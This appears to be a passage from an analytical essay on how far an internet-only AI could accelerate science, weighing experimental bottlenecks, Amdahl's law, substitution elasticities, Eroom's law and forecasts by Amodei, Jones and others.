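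An AI can redo a study's analysis if the researchers have posted their data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models do this for 180 published studies, and concluded that the models can support audits but can't replace expert judgement. In another case, described in Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), a researcher had an AI system test the algorithms in his own published papers. The system reported an error in one paper, and after investigating, he asked the journal to retract it.

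None of these checks can detect a false measurement that is consistent with everything else in the paper. For example, researchers studied breast cancer for decades using a cell line called MDA-MB-435. Genetic tests later showed that the cells came from a melanoma, a skin cancer. Even if a paper's arithmetic was perfect and its analysis easy to reproduce, its conclusions about breast cancer would still be unreliable. An AI can now look the cells up in a public register of misidentified lines, but only because somebody tested their DNA.

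Comparing papers with one another is less reliable than it sounds. Begley and Ellis found that some of the unconfirmed papers had led to hundreds of others that built on the original claim without testing it. At Bayer, findings that several independent groups had published were not noticeably easier to confirm than others. An AI would have to work out which papers tested a claim and which only assumed it. It could probably do this much faster than people, but for some claims it would find no tests.

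### What only a new experiment can supply

Sharing laboratory records can't correct a mistake that nobody has noticed. Earlier studies had reported that more than 100 potential drugs worked in mice with a form of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested the drugs again in the same kind of mouse and found that none slowed the disease. Eight had already failed in clinical trials involving thousands of patients. If the original laboratories had posted all their notebooks online, a careful reader might have doubted the results, but someone would still have had to treat more mice to find out whether the drugs worked.

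An internet-only AI could help by identifying the experiments most worth doing. Google DeepMind asks how soon agents will be able to identify the most valuable datasets for governments to fund. Some of its own staff recently tried to do this for fusion energy with human experts. An AI that had read everything might be very good at this. It could rank the published claims that most other work depends on, mark those that nobody has independently tested, and write a protocol for a laboratory to test each one.

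## How far do experiments set the pace of research?

Laboratories would have to find time for any experiments that an AI recommended, and many scientists say that testing already delays their work. The most direct evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech research group. The researchers surveyed 637 scientists, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and compiled a list of about 2,700 specialised scientific models. The scientists surveyed reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

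About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter.

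The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which, as Hall points out, may have attracted people who use AI a lot. They also relied on the scientists' own estimates, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Google also has an interest in the results, since it sells AI to scientists and is investing in automated laboratories. The figures on checking are perhaps the most credible, because they reflect badly on the kind of product Google sells.

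The growing backlog is hard to interpret. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that the study didn't look at the quality of the untested hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects many are worth considering. Leaving bad ideas untested does little harm, and a laboratory with many good ones can choose the best. The 41 per cent figure therefore suggests that the number of ideas is growing faster than the number of tests, but not that discoveries are slowing down.

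Most of the scientists also named something other than experiments as their main constraint. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer, chosen by 24 per cent overall and 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering. The sample included computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom never use a wet lab.

OpenAI, which also sells AI to scientists, has published a similar study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The team also questioned 251 of them, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. These scientists estimated that without AI their research coding would take nearly three times as long, and coming up with ideas twice as long. About half expected AI to bring some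 discoveries forward by three to six years. These are guesses by people who chose to use AI, and both time savings are in desk work.

In the life sciences, AI seems to help much more with desk work than with laboratory work. In a survey by the non-profit Pistoia Alliance, reported by R&D World, 54 per cent of respondents said AI was helping teams that prepare documents for regulators, but only 1 per cent said it had value in the wet lab.

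### Hours, money and calendar time

Researchers in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and data collection, according to DeepTech深科技. That is more than they spend on data analysis, but only about a fifth of a 40-hour week. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical.

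Working hours are a poor guide to the pace of research, though, because an experiment continues while the scientist is asleep. Suppose a biologist spends an hour a day on a twelve-week mouse study and then two weeks analysing the results. The study takes 84 hours of her time but lasts 2,016 hours. If an AI did the analysis in a minute, the project would still take twelve weeks, down from fourteen. She could use the time she saved to run another study alongside the first and so finish more studies, but each would still need twelve weeks with the mice.

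Most of the money in drug development goes on tests in people. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that companies spent about $1.4 billion for each approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed, and that 69 per cent of it went on clinical trials. They used confidential figures from ten companies, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Trials take most of the time as well. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, studied drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. The successful ones took an average of 10.5 years from the start of the first trial in people to approval. The last four rows of the table give the study's averages, which include the gaps between trials. The other times are typical values.

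| Step | Typical time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human cells double in number | About a day | Growth |
| One genetically edited cell grows into a usable colony | 3 to 6 weeks | Growth |
| A mouse develops from conception to breeding age | 9 to 11 weeks | Growth |
| Long-term safety test in animals | 6 to 9 months | Waiting for slow damage to appear |
| Cancer test in rats | 2 years, plus analysis | Waiting for tumours to appear |
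| Phase I trial: safety, usually in dozens of people | 2.3 years | Raising the dose in steps, recruiting, planning |
| Phase II trial: first good evidence of benefit, often in a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | Recruiting, treatment, follow-up, planning |
| Phase III trial: benefit and safety in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | Recruiting, treatment, follow-up |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | Reading the evidence and asking for more |

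### How much of the delay comes from nature?

Google DeepMind points out that even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. But many of the delays in the table have other causes. Suppose a company wants to test an antidepressant on 1,000 patients for eight weeks each, the time the drug needs to work. If 50 hospitals each recruit one patient a month, recruitment takes 20 months and the whole trial about 22. With 500 hospitals, recruitment would take two months and the whole trial about four.

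The Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster testing can go. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. A trial of 30,000 people began on 27 July, and by mid-November 95 participants had caught Covid-19, of whom 90 had received a placebo. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Testing went quickly because the government had paid for much of the work in advance, the stages overlapped, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trial soon recorded enough cases.

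Anyone with an internet connection could read the genome, so an internet-only AI might have designed the vaccine in an afternoon, but this would have saved less than two days out of eleven months. The human designers relied on years of laboratory work on related viruses, which the AI could have read about but not done. The episode supports both sides. Most of the ten years that a new medicine usually takes can't be due to nature alone. But once money and urgency had removed the avoidable delays, designing the vaccine took less than 1 per cent of the remaining time.

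Some delays are queues. In 2024, astronomers requested about nine times as much observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope as was available. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers who ran it thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and that equipment running continuously could have cut it to one or two weeks. An AI could do that planning without a laboratory, but somebody would have to pay for the equipment.

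A small budget can also rule out a promising idea. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) reports that Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that is out of control in most cancers. It produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which nobody in her laboratory had thought of. Weeks later she repeated the request, adding the deadlines and budget of a PhD, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

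Other delays would remain even with unlimited money. In a Scandinavian trial published in 1994, researchers gave 4,444 people with heart disease either a placebo or simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. After about five years, 30 per cent fewer people had died in the simvastatin group. With ten times as many patients, the researchers would have recorded as many deaths in about six months, but they might well have missed the benefit, because drugs of this kind take a year or so to have much effect on deaths.

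Better knowledge can sometimes shorten these waits too. Early trials of HIV drugs waited for patients to develop AIDS or die. Once researchers established that the amount of virus in the blood predicted both, they could measure the virus after 24 or 48 weeks instead. Researchers also use AlphaFold's predictions to interpret X-ray measurements. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that, by the end of the study period, more than half of new structures of proteins with no close relative of known structure had started from these predictions.

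But a shortcut that seems reasonable can be dangerously wrong. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with more of these beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in a large trial of two of them, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. An AI that had read everything published by 1985 would have found good arguments for prescribing the drugs.

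Scientists also need time to change how they work. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers what might limit AI's effect on their field. The researchers doubted that AI could greatly speed up designing and running experiments, but they thought it could greatly speed up writing and publishing papers. All eight considered the time scientists take to adopt new tools a critical bottleneck. Eight people is a very small sample, but their answer suggests that institutions cause some of the delay in work both inside and outside the laboratory.

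### Cheaper experiments, fewer drugs

If a shortage of experiments were the main obstacle to finding drugs, the past few decades should have produced many more new drugs, because experiments became much faster and cheaper. In 2012, the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein had fallen by 90% since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing was more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s.

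Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly 80-fold fall. Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the number of experiments sets the pace. It doesn't show that experiments are unimportant, because the ones that became cheap were early tests on molecules and cells, while trials in people became larger and more expensive. Scannell and colleagues also suggested causes that have little to do with science: regulators had become more cautious, companies had spent carelessly in good years, and each new drug had to improve on all the old ones, many of which had become cheap.

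The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. Researchers including Scannell reported this in 2020 and attributed it partly to better information about which biological targets to aim at. Companies had also moved towards rare diseases, where trials are usually smaller, so better information can't explain the whole change.

### A better test or more tests?

Scannell and Jim Bosley, who builds mathematical models of disease, proposed another explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They argued that the most important factor is predictive validity, which is how well a test, such as a mouse study, predicts the outcome that matters, such as benefit to patients. They measured it as a correlation, where 1 means the test ranks drugs exactly as results in patients would and 0 means it is useless. In their model, raising the correlation by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even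 a hundred times as many candidates.

A simplified version of the model gives similar results. Suppose one drug candidate in 1,000 would work in people, and a company tests many candidates on mice and takes the highest-scoring one into clinical trials. The table shows the chance that this drug works, assuming that mouse scores and benefits to patients both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between mouse score and benefit | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
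|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 29% | 42% |

A company that screens 10,000 candidates using a test with a correlation of 0.4 has a 5 per cent chance of success. Raising the correlation to 0.5 would increase that to 9 per cent, while screening ten times as many candidates would increase it only to 7 per cent. Screening more candidates brings diminishing returns because the highest scorer is increasingly likely to be a drug that works unusually well in mice, and a better test makes it more likely that the highest scorer works in people.

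Scannell and Bosley suspect that average predictive validity has fallen because researchers stop needing good tests once those tests have led to effective drugs. A drug that kills bacteria in a dish and cures infected mice will often cure people, so researchers found many antibiotics and then moved on to other diseases. The diseases that remain often have misleading tests. Between 2002 and 2012, for example, companies tried 244 compounds against Alzheimer's disease in clinical trials, and regulators approved one. The hypothesis is plausible but hard to check, because hardly anyone has measured the predictive validity of old tests.

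If the argument is right, an AI that merely produces more ideas would do little to speed up research. If it proposed a hundred times as many drugs but were no better at telling which would work, the results would be disappointing, as they were when chemists learned to make 800 times as many molecules.

An AI with good judgement could make drug trials more productive by picking better drugs to test. Only about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter phase I trials are eventually approved, so companies start trials of roughly 13 drugs for each success. An AI that doubled the success rate would halve that number and save hundreds of millions of dollars per approved drug. Each successful drug might still spend ten years in trials, but trials with the same hospitals and patients could yield twice as many approved drugs.

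Some of that improvement may be possible without new experiments. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Much of that evidence is public, so an internet-only AI could search it for links to every disease. It could also work out which mouse studies had misled people, at least where companies have published their failures. Companies already use genetic evidence, though, so the AI would gain only from the links they had missed.

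Finding out whether one test is slightly better than another is much harder. A researcher would need about 250 drugs that had been through both the mouse test and human trials to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with reasonable confidence. Most diseases have far fewer such drugs. The AI might understand the biology well enough to guess which test is better, but it couldn't confirm the guess from past results. If every existing test for a disease is poor, somebody has to develop a better one in a laboratory and compare its results with what happens to patients.

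### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The decline extends beyond medicine. In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of research effort in several industries with the growth it produced. They found that keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Google's *Economic Opportunity*, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

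These figures are good evidence that adding researchers doesn't speed up progress in proportion. A very fast reader of the existing literature might also get less from each additional year of thought. But the figures can't show how much of the fall in research productivity is due to experiments. Bloom and colleagues usually measured research effort by dividing spending by the wages of highly educated workers. If that wage is $100,000, a clinical trial costing $200 million counts as 2,000 researchers, even if most of the money went on hospital care and hardly any on thinking. Part of the fall also comes from measuring progress in percentages, since a 2 per cent improvement to a modern chip adds far more computing power than a 2 per cent improvement to an old one.

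Another possibility is that the average researcher has become less able. The Noahpinion article *A golden age of science is coming* quotes an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 per cent, because the most talented people were already doing research. On that estimate, it now takes about two researchers to do what one did before. That is much less than the 18-fold increase for computer chips, so lower ability can explain only part of the decline.

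Noahpinion argues that AI removes this limit, because anyone with enough computer chips can run more copies of a capable system. The thousandth copy would be as able as the first, which is not true of the thousandth person a university hires. But in the past, countries that hired more scientists usually built more laboratories for them too. We therefore can't use Bloom's figures to predict what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and the number of laboratories stayed the same.

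## How much faster would science go if only the thinking became fast?

A rule from computer engineering gives a first estimate. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that speeding up one part of a computation has a limited effect, because the other parts take as long as before. Engineers turned his argument into a formula, which they call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not sped up + share sped up ÷ how many times faster that share becomes)

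Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 40 weeks of thinking and 60 of experiments that don't overlap. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would take 60 weeks and go 1.67 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on the share of time spent thinking.

| Thinking | Experiments | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 80 weeks | 20 weeks | 5 times |
| 40 weeks | 60 weeks | 1.67 times |
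| 10 weeks | 90 weeks | 1.11 times |

In the project with 40 weeks of thinking, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as people gives a speed-up of 1.56, and an infinitely fast one adds little more. Kurzweil's prediction that one year would be like a millennium requires a thousandfold speed-up. Even with instant thinking, a 100-week project could reach that only if its experiments took no more than about 17 hours in total.

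These figures measure latency, which is how long one project or experiment takes. The gain in throughput, the number of experiments a laboratory finishes per week, may be smaller still. If the machines stand idle for 40 out of every 100 weeks while people think, instant thinking lets the laboratory run 1.67 times as many experiments. But many laboratories run several projects at once, so one team uses the machines while another is writing. If the machines are already busy all the time, instant thinking can help the laboratory choose better experiments but not run more of them.

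### A hundred times faster at the desk

Robots could speed up the experiments as well. Hebenstreit and colleagues, who divided biomedical research into nine tasks, estimated that cognitive tasks could go at most about 100 times as fast and physical ones 25 times. With both speed-ups, the 40 weeks of thinking would shrink to 0.4 and the 60 weeks of experiments to 2.4, so the project would go about 36 times as fast. An internet-only AI could speed up only the thinking, so the project would still take 60.4 weeks, which is 1.66 times as fast.

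The bounds come from 20 speed-up factors that the researchers collected from 16 publications. Most fell into either a low group, below 3, or a high group, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. The researchers used the low group to estimate that the systems of early 2025 could speed up both kinds of task about 2 times, and the high group to set the upper bounds.

The highest reported speed-ups are hard to compare because they count human time differently. One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors reported needing 10 to 40 hours of work, a speed-up of 75 to 300 times. Another finished a cycle of purely computational research in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. Its stated speed-up of 150 to 300 times counts every hour in those weeks, including nights and weekends. Counting only a 40-hour working week, the speed-up would be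 35 to 70 times.

Some of the physical speedup factors measure throughput. A robot chemist did 688 experiments in 8 days, and a person would have needed about half a day for each. That made the robot roughly 40 times as productive, because it handled 16 samples at a time and worked around the clock, but an individual reaction didn't necessarily finish any sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that publications may favour impressive results.

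In their example, a three-year project consists of 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of physical work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of waiting for biology, which nobody can shorten. With both speed-ups at their upper bounds, the project finishes ten times as fast, in 3.6 months, and the biological waiting makes up 83 per cent of that time. With only the cognitive speed-up, it finishes three times as fast, in about 12 months.

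That threefold gain is larger than the 1.66 above because two-thirds of the time in their example is cognitive. The eight senior researchers they consulted reported a similar share, 73 per cent, for projects they had led. But Hebenstreit and colleagues count getting ethical approval and publishing the results as cognitive work, and much of that time is spent waiting for other people. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. An AI that writes the paper in a minute would not shorten that wait. The threefold gain therefore depends on journals and ethics committees also changing how they work.

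Most of the eight researchers doubted that AI could speed up experiments as much as the upper bounds suggest, and one pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Seven thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high for generating hypotheses. They are right that a good hypothesis takes more than fast reading, but they were asked to imagine an AI that none of them could have used.

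### When thinking can replace experiments

More thinking may reduce the number of experiments a project needs, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. If thinking took almost no time, researchers would do far more of it, and some of it would replace experiments, as simulated airflow replaced most of Boeing's wind-tunnel tests. If extra calculation cut the 60 weeks of experiments to 20, the project would go five times as fast.

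Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. A standard formula that keeps this number constant, with equal weight on the two inputs, is:

output = (½ × reasoning^r + ½ × experiments^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

Reasoning, experiments and output all start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/reasoning + 1/experiments). If experiments stay at 1 while reasoning grows without limit, 1/reasoning approaches zero and output at most doubles. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of (reasoning × experiments), so output has no ceiling. The table shows how output changes as reasoning grows and the number of experiments stays the same.

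| Elasticity | 10 times the reasoning | 100 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

The row for 0.5 exactly matches Amdahl's law for a project divided equally between thinking and experiments. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to science as a whole is therefore assuming an elasticity of 0.5, usually without saying so. At an elasticity of 2, an AI with enough computing power could make up for almost any shortage of laboratories.

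The elasticity probably differs between fields, and it may change over time within a field. Reasoning may replace experiments easily at first, while there are still unread papers to learn from and careless experimental designs to fix. Later, the remaining experiments will tend to be those whose results nobody can calculate. A forecaster who measured the elasticity early on would then overestimate how much faster reasoning could speed up science later.

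### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks the elasticity is well below 1 for the economy as a whole. He calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers do the arithmetic almost instantly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

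Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for how much output grows if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity)). They apply the formula to work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in that third raises total output by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by half, and with 0.75 it more than triples.

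The same formula gives a rough estimate for drug development, where clinical trials account for about 69 per cent of the cost. If we generously assume that the rest is all thinking, making thinking free and unlimited would raise the output of new drugs by 45 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and roughly triple it at 0.75. These elasticities are only illustrations, since 0.3 is meant for tasks in the economy at large and might be too high or too low for drugs.

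Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is more directly relevant. They ask what would have happened if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They estimate that at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. An internet-only AI is in much the same position, because it can keep improving at desk work but can't take over any lab work. However, Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

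Software can also remove weak links, without anyone building a robot. In the weak-link model, tilling the soil is one task, whether a person does it with a hoe or a tractor. Finding a protein's shape is likewise one task, and for many purposes scientists now do it with AlphaFold instead of X-rays. How much an internet-only AI could speed up science depends partly on how many other laboratory tasks have computational substitutes that no one has found yet.

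People who expect faster change mostly disagree about how long the remaining weak links will last. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have, and economic growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects earlier automation, so it predicts at least 30 per cent by then. Both figures include the effect of machines that do physical work, so they are too high for an AI that can't.

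### Does computing power limit AI research?

Economists have tried to estimate the elasticity in AI research, where the experiments run on computers. This matters because some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the programs that make better AI systems, faster and faster, even if the number of chips stays the same. That could happen if reasoning can replace experiments. Otherwise, researchers, whether human or AI, will eventually have to wait for chips to run their experiments on.

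Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the labs responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests one can easily be substituted for the other. Computing per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

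Results from small models may not hold for the largest ones, so Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, in which labs buy experiments near the size of their largest models instead of raw computing. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

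The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is better, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, so they assumed that every company in every year had used a third as much computing on research as on training its models. An error in this ratio wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed. They warn that such a change could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

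Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They asked instead how much a slightly better model would have to help researchers for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

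Their calculation starts from the recent trend that research effort and the efficiency of AI programs have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort seems to yield about 1 per cent more efficiency. That gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by more than 1 per cent, so each full point must raise it by more than about 15 per cent.

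The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic staff later said AI had made them about four times as productive, which is 9 per cent per point over those 16 points. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own estimates. They also think the benefit per point is increasing, so their calculation doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

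They expect some accelerations to be short. If training a model involves two expensive processes and AI finds ways to make only one of them cheaper, progress will be fast at first but will slow once nearly all the cost is in the other. Amdahl's law therefore applies even in AI research, which has no wet lab.

An internet-only AI with enough chips could take part in this kind of research, which might produce a much better reasoner. That wouldn't necessarily advance biology faster, because the reasoner would still have the same biological data. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate of the elasticity for a wet-lab science.

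### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei made the best-known argument for a large speed-up in biology in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and works perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are also scarce.

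Amodei lists five things that can limit the benefit of greater intelligence. The outside world moves at its own speed; cells and animals, for example, take time to grow. Some fields, such as particle physics, lack data. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and their own habits. And nobody can break the laws of physics. He thinks these limits will matter most at first, and that AI will gradually find ways around many of them. For example, an AI might develop a cell test that replaces a slower animal test.

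He forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal speed. He bases this on a guess that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Few people make these discoveries, and the same people often make several, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits how many are made. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes time.

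One of his examples is CRISPR. Biologists noticed its DNA repeats in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This history supports both sides. In 2005, three groups compared sequences in databases and found that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses. An AI could have done that as soon as the sequences were public. But biologists needed an experiment in 2007 to show that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and another in 2011 to find a piece of RNA that the best-known gene-editing version needs. A better reasoner might have suggested both experiments years earlier, but someone would still have had to run them.

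More importantly, Amodei says his AI would run experiments, by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. His tenfold figure is therefore a forecast for an AI with laboratories. In the 100-week project, instant thinking would make the work ten times faster only if the experiments also shrank from 60 weeks to 10. If Amodei is right that even a country of geniuses with laboratories would manage only about ten times the normal speed, we should expect an internet-only AI to do worse in biology, perhaps much worse.

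He has since made stronger claims about AI research than about medicine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors without human help. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel the following month, he said that the effects on medicine would take longer, because after a discovery somebody still has to manufacture the drug, get it approved and deliver it to patients. The two positions are compatible because AI experiments can be run in a data centre.

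### What stays scarce

DeBardeleben starts from the same premise as Amodei, that machines become better and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer, but doesn't predict how much faster science would go. He argues that this would cause a "scarcity inversion", in which ideas and analyses become plentiful and four other things limit science: choosing what to pursue, physical access to nature, validation, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision.

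He illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has instrument time for only two. Making the AI a thousand times faster would lengthen the list of proposals, but the laboratory would still have instrument time for only two materials.

DeBardeleben anticipates the objection that choosing and validating are partly reasoning. He replies that reasoning still can't supply a missing measurement or the authority to accept a risk, and that this authority has to come from an institution.

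This reply is a large concession. Suppose exactly one of the 40 compositions works. A laboratory that measures two at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. An AI that could reliably narrow the 40 to six would raise the chance to 33 per cent, and one that could reliably narrow them to two would raise it to 100 per cent. Better reasoning could therefore make the same two measurements 20 times as likely to find the working composition. Of the four scarcities, choosing what to pursue looks much less permanent than the others, at least when the goal is clear.

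However, reasoning can only narrow the list if the simulations are right about which materials are good. DeBardeleben warns that many proposals can look plausible while resting on the same mistaken assumption, and recommends keeping some instrument time for experiments that could prove the assumption wrong. He works at a national laboratory, which benefits if people believe facilities will become more valuable. But his advice is sound even for people who expect AI to be very good at choosing, because without those experiments they couldn't find out if it was choosing badly.

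## What changes if the AI can choose or order experiments?

DeBardeleben's laboratory could measure only two of its 40 candidate materials, and people decided which two. An AI that could book the instrument itself would no longer be internet-only, but it might need little more than an account to do so. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a cloud laboratory as an automated wet lab that customers run remotely through software. In that project, OpenAI's model GPT-5 sent designs to a laboratory in Boston as data files, and the measurements came back the same way.

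Contract laboratories are an older route. They synthesise compounds, breed mice or sequence DNA for customers who can pay and pass their checks. Even the Boston laboratory, which belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, ordered its DNA in bulk from a contractor. An AI can also lead to experiments by giving advice. Gary Peltz tested the liver drugs that Co-Scientist suggested, so Co-Scientist in effect caused a new measurement, though Peltz decided whether to make it.

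The restriction could still last if people chose to enforce it. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warns that AI could let people with little or no training run experiments with questionable goals. He and colleagues have described how it might help someone mass-produce viruses, so laboratories have good reason to check who is ordering what. But AI companies are already connecting their models to laboratories, so a forecast about an AI that can't run experiments may not apply for long.

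### Getting more from each experiment

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The page assumes an AI that can get experiments done, and argues that the need for them would slow the AI down much less than people expect.

The supplement accepts Amdahl's law, which implies that speeding up thinking does not by itself shorten the time spent on experiments. But it argues that a fast-thinking AI can find ways to reduce that time too. The AI can look for the answer in old data, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many quick, rough tests in parallel, or one complicated test whose results take a lot of thought to untangle. It can also design faster instruments. If it has ten plausible guesses, it can sometimes build a device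 that works whichever guess is right, without testing them first.

People already behave like this when experiments are expensive. The designers of a space probe get one launch, so they spend a long time getting it right and fill it with instruments that they can redirect from Earth. Programmers can run a trial almost for free, so they write software that half works and then fix it. This comparison is good evidence that thought can make up for scarce tests, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly, since space probes usually take longer to develop than software.

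The supplement uses general relativity as its example of old data. It argues that waiting for the 1919 eclipse delayed nothing, because careful thinkers already knew from Mercury's orbit that Einstein was right. But on the rough estimate given earlier, Mercury's orbit raised the odds that he was right only about sevenfold, which leaves considerable room for doubt.

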